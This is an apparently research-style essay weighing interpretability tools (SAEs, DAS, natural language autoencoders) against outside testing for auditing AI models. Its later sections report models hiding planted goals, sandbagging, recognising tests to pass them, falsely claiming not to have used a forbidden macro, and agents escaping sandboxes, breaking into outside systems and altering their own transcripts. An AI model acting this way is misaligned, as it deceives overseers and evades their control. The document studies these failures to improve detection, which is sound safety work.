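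Random networks are a valuable negative control because any mechanism a method finds in one can't have come from training. Ordinary DAS, which uses only linear alignments, did much better on this control. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of DAS roughly followed the model's progress at the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. However, DAS was sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that even a linear alignment can learn part of the task.

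The same control applies to SAEs. If features from a random network look as meaningful as features from a trained one, then looking meaningful is not evidence that the trained network learned them. The features could reflect patterns in the text, some of which remain even after random processing.

Flexible alignments can also hide real differences between layers. On a task that compares two pairs of vectors, researchers using linear alignments found the algorithm's variables in a small network's first two layers, but much less clearly in the third. With nonlinear alignments, they found the variables almost perfectly in all three layers, so the results no longer indicated where the network computes them.

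The theorem proves that an alignment exists, but not that an alignment learned from examples will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the indirect object alignments on names that were not in the training data, accuracy was low, which showed that the alignments had captured something about particular names rather than a general rule.

### Features that change between runs

Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues as evidence that SAE features are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity. They also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which separately trained SAEs found different features but similar subspaces. The number of features that researchers allow can change the result, because a larger SAE may split one broad feature into several narrow ones.

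The sparsity penalty helps explain why. Suppose a network represents "red" and "circle" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and an image contains a red circle. An SAE with only these two features needs both, each at strength 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A larger SAE has room for a third feature, "red circle", halfway between them. That feature alone can reproduce the same hidden state at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the third feature if red circles are common enough, even if the network never uses "red circle" as a single feature. The two SAEs describe the same plane with different numbers of features.

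A claim that a model represents colour and shape in a certain subspace can still hold after the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is retrained, even when a claim about one numbered feature doesn't. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature should check whether it reappears in a second SAE before treating it as evidence.

### Three replies

Sutter and colleagues favour restricting the alignments only when researchers have a reason to, such as using linear alignments for a property that seems to be represented linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh accuracy against complexity, as they did with probes, and nobody has a principled way to set the balance. The restriction removes the most extreme cases, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. The directions $s + d$ and $s - d$ in the toy network are linear and perpendicular, so DAS could find them and return the false account.

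Hu and colleagues propose keeping whatever stays the same across conditions. They point to studies in which language models of different sizes, and the same model at different stages of training, used similar algorithms even though different components carried them out. Requiring an explanation to hold after retraining would remove many accidental explanations, but it could also remove detail. The most stable description of the toy network is that it outputs twice the sum of its inputs, which anyone could learn from the outputs. A real mechanism can also be specific to one model, and a developer investigating that model needs to know about it.

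The third reply is to accept several valid descriptions, as Williams and colleagues do, and to judge each by how well it supports prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. After Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can activate normally dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues defended DAS on similar grounds in 2024, arguing that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model.

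This works for accounts at different levels of detail. It is less convincing for the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared accounts that have the same purpose and level of detail but describe conflicting steps. Whether it works also depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to steer a model can use any account that predicts the effects of steering. But if the goal is to predict how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation, each account may give a different prediction, and only one can be right.

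### What would settle it

The most informative experiment would test whether a method can distinguish a network's known algorithm from rival algorithms for the same task. Researchers could use InterpBench's training procedure to make several networks that do one task by different known algorithms, and add some networks with random weights. Investigators would then analyze the networks without knowing which was which. With a trustworthy method, they would identify the right algorithm in each trained network, reject the others, and find none of the algorithms in the random networks. Current benchmarks measure how well a method ranks the true circuit's connections, but not how many false algorithms would also have passed.

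Success would still have to carry over to ordinary models. Researchers can test accounts of an ordinary model by listing those that fit the evidence so far, finding an input or intervention for which they predict different results, and trying it. In the XOR network this may leave thousands of accounts, because the network has so little behaviour to test. A language model provides far more possible tests, but also far more accounts to consider. If two accounts predict the same results for every input and every possible change to the network, no experiment can separate them, and researchers can use whichever is more convenient.

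## Whether looking inside finds what outside testing misses

An auditor doesn't need a complete account of a model's mechanism. If the auditor can tell from an activation that a model is hiding something, the reading is useful even if several different circuits would explain it. The auditor still has to ask whether outside testing would have found the same thing with less effort.

To test a model systematically from outside, testers vary the wording of prompts to see which details change the answer. They also put the model in simulated situations where misbehaving would benefit it. In one such test by Anthropic, testers tell the model that an engineer who is about to retire it is having an affair, then check whether it attempts blackmail. If testers can see the model's written reasoning, they read that too.

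Looking inside a model takes more work than testing it from outside, so it has to add something that the tests don't provide. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which outside tests find 90 and an internal method finds 60. The internal method finds nothing new if all 60 are among the 90, but it is valuable if its 60 include 8 of the 10 that the tests missed, even though it finds fewer faults overall. It is also useful if it shows why a known fault occurs and that leads to a repair.

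### Searching for a planted goal

In an auditing game, researchers plant a goal in a model and auditors try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. It had learned about these errors from documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason. Auditors had to find the goal that explained these behaviors.

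Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. Because the successful teams had both advantages, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success depended crucially on the training data. Someone who searches the data for "reward model" can find the invented study without reading any activations. Also, only one team was limited to queries, so its failure might partly reflect who was on it.

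Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but not with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. The first SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the task harder by training their tools only on generic text. The tools were an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. To succeed, the agent's report had to establish that the target knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just list the target's odd habits.

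Agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12–15% of audits, compared with under 3% for the baselines, according to the technology site Noqta. They did this without any training data to search. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and read a description of this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits, and it didn't reliably help in any version of the task.

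Most of these audits still failed. Repeating them would help, since ten independent audits with a 13% success rate have a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% at a 3% success rate. But the developer would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right. The benchmark's only target model had the problem the agents were looking for, so the results don't show how often they would report a problem in a model without one.

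The NLA also had help that it wouldn't get in a real audit. The researchers trained it just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the altered model had found a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network described individual habits but not their common cause, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also started as a copy of the altered model, so its mention of the Oxford study may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. Running it on activations from an unaltered Haiku would help show which, but an auditor who only wants to find the problem could use the clue either way.

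Searching the training data worked well when the agents looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often found the study almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no benefit. Agents with all the training data did worse because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and mostly searched there, and the NLA did help them. A developer who has the training data should probably search it first, but a model can also learn a bad behavior by trial and error, in which case there may be no document that reveals the cause.

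*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools more broadly than a test with a single planted goal can. It covers 56 models that have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them and don't admit to it when asked. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped the investigating agent, but it did best with tools that test from outside, especially ones that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that did well on their own didn't improve the agent's results, so a tool's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it will help an investigation.

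Neither approach has worked reliably on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In a game where one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to identify them, neither outside tests nor simple internal methods could consistently tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability. Further training restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also improved some honest models, so using it to detect sandbagging could produce false alarms.

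### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

SAEs have done badly on other practical tasks too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected a probe built from a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because its parts would be easier to interpret. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reports that this was mostly false. The team had similarly poor results when it used SAEs to remove knowledge from a model (unlearning).

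Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They included conditions that might favour SAEs, such as few training examples or many wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

*AxBench* (2025) compared methods for detecting a chosen concept in a model's activations and for making the model write about that concept. One of the best detection methods was a simple difference between average activations. Asking the model in the prompt to write about the concept worked better than every method that changed its activations. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

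All these comparisons begin with a concept the researchers have already chosen. Someone who can name the concept and collect examples of it doesn't need a list of millions of unlabelled features. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, and DeepMind's team still considers them useful for finding things researchers didn't expect. For most projects, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and using more complicated methods only if these fail.

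### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, and running more tests of the same kind won't reveal this. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an activation direction associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Steering a model this way can affect more than its target, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but internal access still revealed that the perfect score was misleading.

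Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also looked for cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation was artificial. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

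Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, and NLAs often make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the NLA's readings changed when they made the model more or less likely to suspect one. For each transcript, the NLA described the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's replies. The researchers counted a transcript as "aware" if a second model judged that at least one description referred to a test. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the second model 97% of the time.

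The researchers first compared tests with ordinary use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, Opus was counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test. Noqta reports rates of 26% for a set of coding problems, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, Claude was counted as aware in two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

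The researchers then steered Opus towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the share of aware transcripts rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The share of aware transcripts stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

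This is good evidence that the descriptions track whether Opus suspects a test. The percentages are much less informative, because a transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, which magnifies small errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. It can also miss obvious cases. In the blackmail test, reading the transcripts would have caught more cases than the NLA did, because Opus often wrote about its suspicion and the 50 tokens apparently rarely came from the relevant passage.

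A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might realize this only when asked, and that a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that a follow-up question or an ordinary probe might detect the same thing. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear how much the NLA finds that these methods would miss.

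### Tracing a fault to its cause

Internal readings have helped researchers find the causes of known faults, which is a different task from discovering new ones. Outside testing had already caught the early Opus 4.6 replying in Russian to English prompts, as an earlier section described. The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They found the same pattern in transcripts where Opus switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples, which the developer could fix.

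In another case, the researchers gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and a code tool they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deliberate deception. The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had calculated 491 before it used the tool, and they mentioned deception only when it wrote the answer. An attribution graph also showed that the earlier result influenced the answer more than the tool's output did. Opus probably hadn't planned to mislead the user, although it should have reported the discrepancy.

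During its training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. Anyone who read the script carefully could have spotted the contradiction. The NLA's descriptions also suggested a possible motive, because they referred to misleading a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned.

The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, has produced similar clues. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the lens showed words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection" when Claude read fabricated search results, though its reply did not necessarily use them. In intentionally misaligned models, it also showed signs of deceptive intent on a prompt that gave no outward reason to expect any. The lens can therefore pick up unspoken content, but these are selected cases, so they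 don't show how often it would miss a problem.

### Investigations of real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report mentions activations or interpretability. According to OpenAI, even its own researchers no longer had access to the main model by then.

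The transcripts were not entirely reliable. The agents had researched how to edit or delete them, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry takes the incident as an argument for reading activations, but it supports reading text at least as well, because OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system wasn't running, and nobody read the activations either, so the incident can't show which method would have worked better.

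Anthropic has used interpretability in its own investigations. It disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, although testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cites this assessment as an example of work the interpretability team has invested heavily in, and argues that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Using internal readings for this is sensible, but a real incident has no planted answer to check them against.

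### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

The case for looking inside a model depends partly on how much researchers can learn from its written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices about how to build models could make it ineffective.

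By late 2026, there was evidence that monitorability was declining. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

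A model that can reason silently may still write down its plans, especially on long tasks, but its overseers can no longer assume that a complicated plan would have to appear in the text. This makes it more urgent to monitor the model's internals. The monitoring is no more accurate than before, however, and an activation can be just as hard to interpret as a transcript that leaves out the important step.

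### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. Its new approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability, is to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence and measure progress on proxy tasks. Success on a good proxy task, such as suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, would convince the researchers that they had come closer to their real goal.

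The team made this change partly because of its experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and improved measures such as reconstruction error, but didn't know how small the error had to be or what a given error implied about an SAE's usefulness. Nanda and colleagues think they would have learned faster from practical tasks. They think a nearly complete account of a network is still far out of reach, though they see some use in reverse engineering and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time.

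Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. The team had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

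Anthropic says its internal monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence, but they can already help find problems that outside monitoring might miss, according to Sina's summary of the announcement (2026). This is reasonable because the two kinds of monitor can complement each other, as Anthropic's probe and language model filters do.

DeepMind's announcement drew criticism from people who want more ambitious research. One commenter argued that nobody can plan a major breakthrough by asking how it will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. Another, a longstanding critic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the field should have foreseen the disappointing results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the new standard of success. It argues that internal methods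 take more resources than outside methods, so judging them against outside methods favours research that improves a score over research that produces understanding. The post counts NLAs as a failure by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

The warning about incentives is fair, but a developer with a week to audit a model has to choose between methods, and a promise of eventual understanding doesn't help them choose. DeepMind's year of work on SAEs also suggests that researchers who aim for understanding need practical tests to tell whether they are making progress.

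A probe or an NLA can reveal a problem, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. If reverse engineering could account for nearly everything a network computes, researchers would have much better grounds for saying that the network has no hidden goal. Many researchers still think this is worth pursuing. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30–60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100–200 on reverse engineering. These estimates predate Anthropic's announcement. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

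### A comparison that could settle it

A fair comparison would separate the kinds of access that the 2025 auditing game combined. Researchers could prepare several dozen models, some with planted faults and others with an equal amount of harmless extra training. Teams with the same time, computing budget and experience would audit them. One group would have only prompts and written reasoning, a second would also have the weights and activations, and a third would have the training data instead of the weights. All of them would choose their tools and settings, including which layers to read, in advance.

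When scoring the groups, researchers should count false accusations as well as faults found, and record which faults each group missed. They should also test many models. If the outside group caught 12 of 20 faults and the internal group caught 15, the difference could easily be chance. AI agents make a large comparison practical, but repeated audits of one model can't replace audits of many different ones.

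Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so developers should also run the comparison on models they are about to release. Before each release, one team with access to the model's internals and another without it would each list the problems they expect. After several months of use, the developer would check which of those problems had occurred. If the team with access repeatedly predicted problems that the other team had missed, without raising many more false alarms, that would justify the cost of looking inside. Otherwise, the money would be better spent on more outside testing, at least until models' written reasoning revealed too little for that testing to work.
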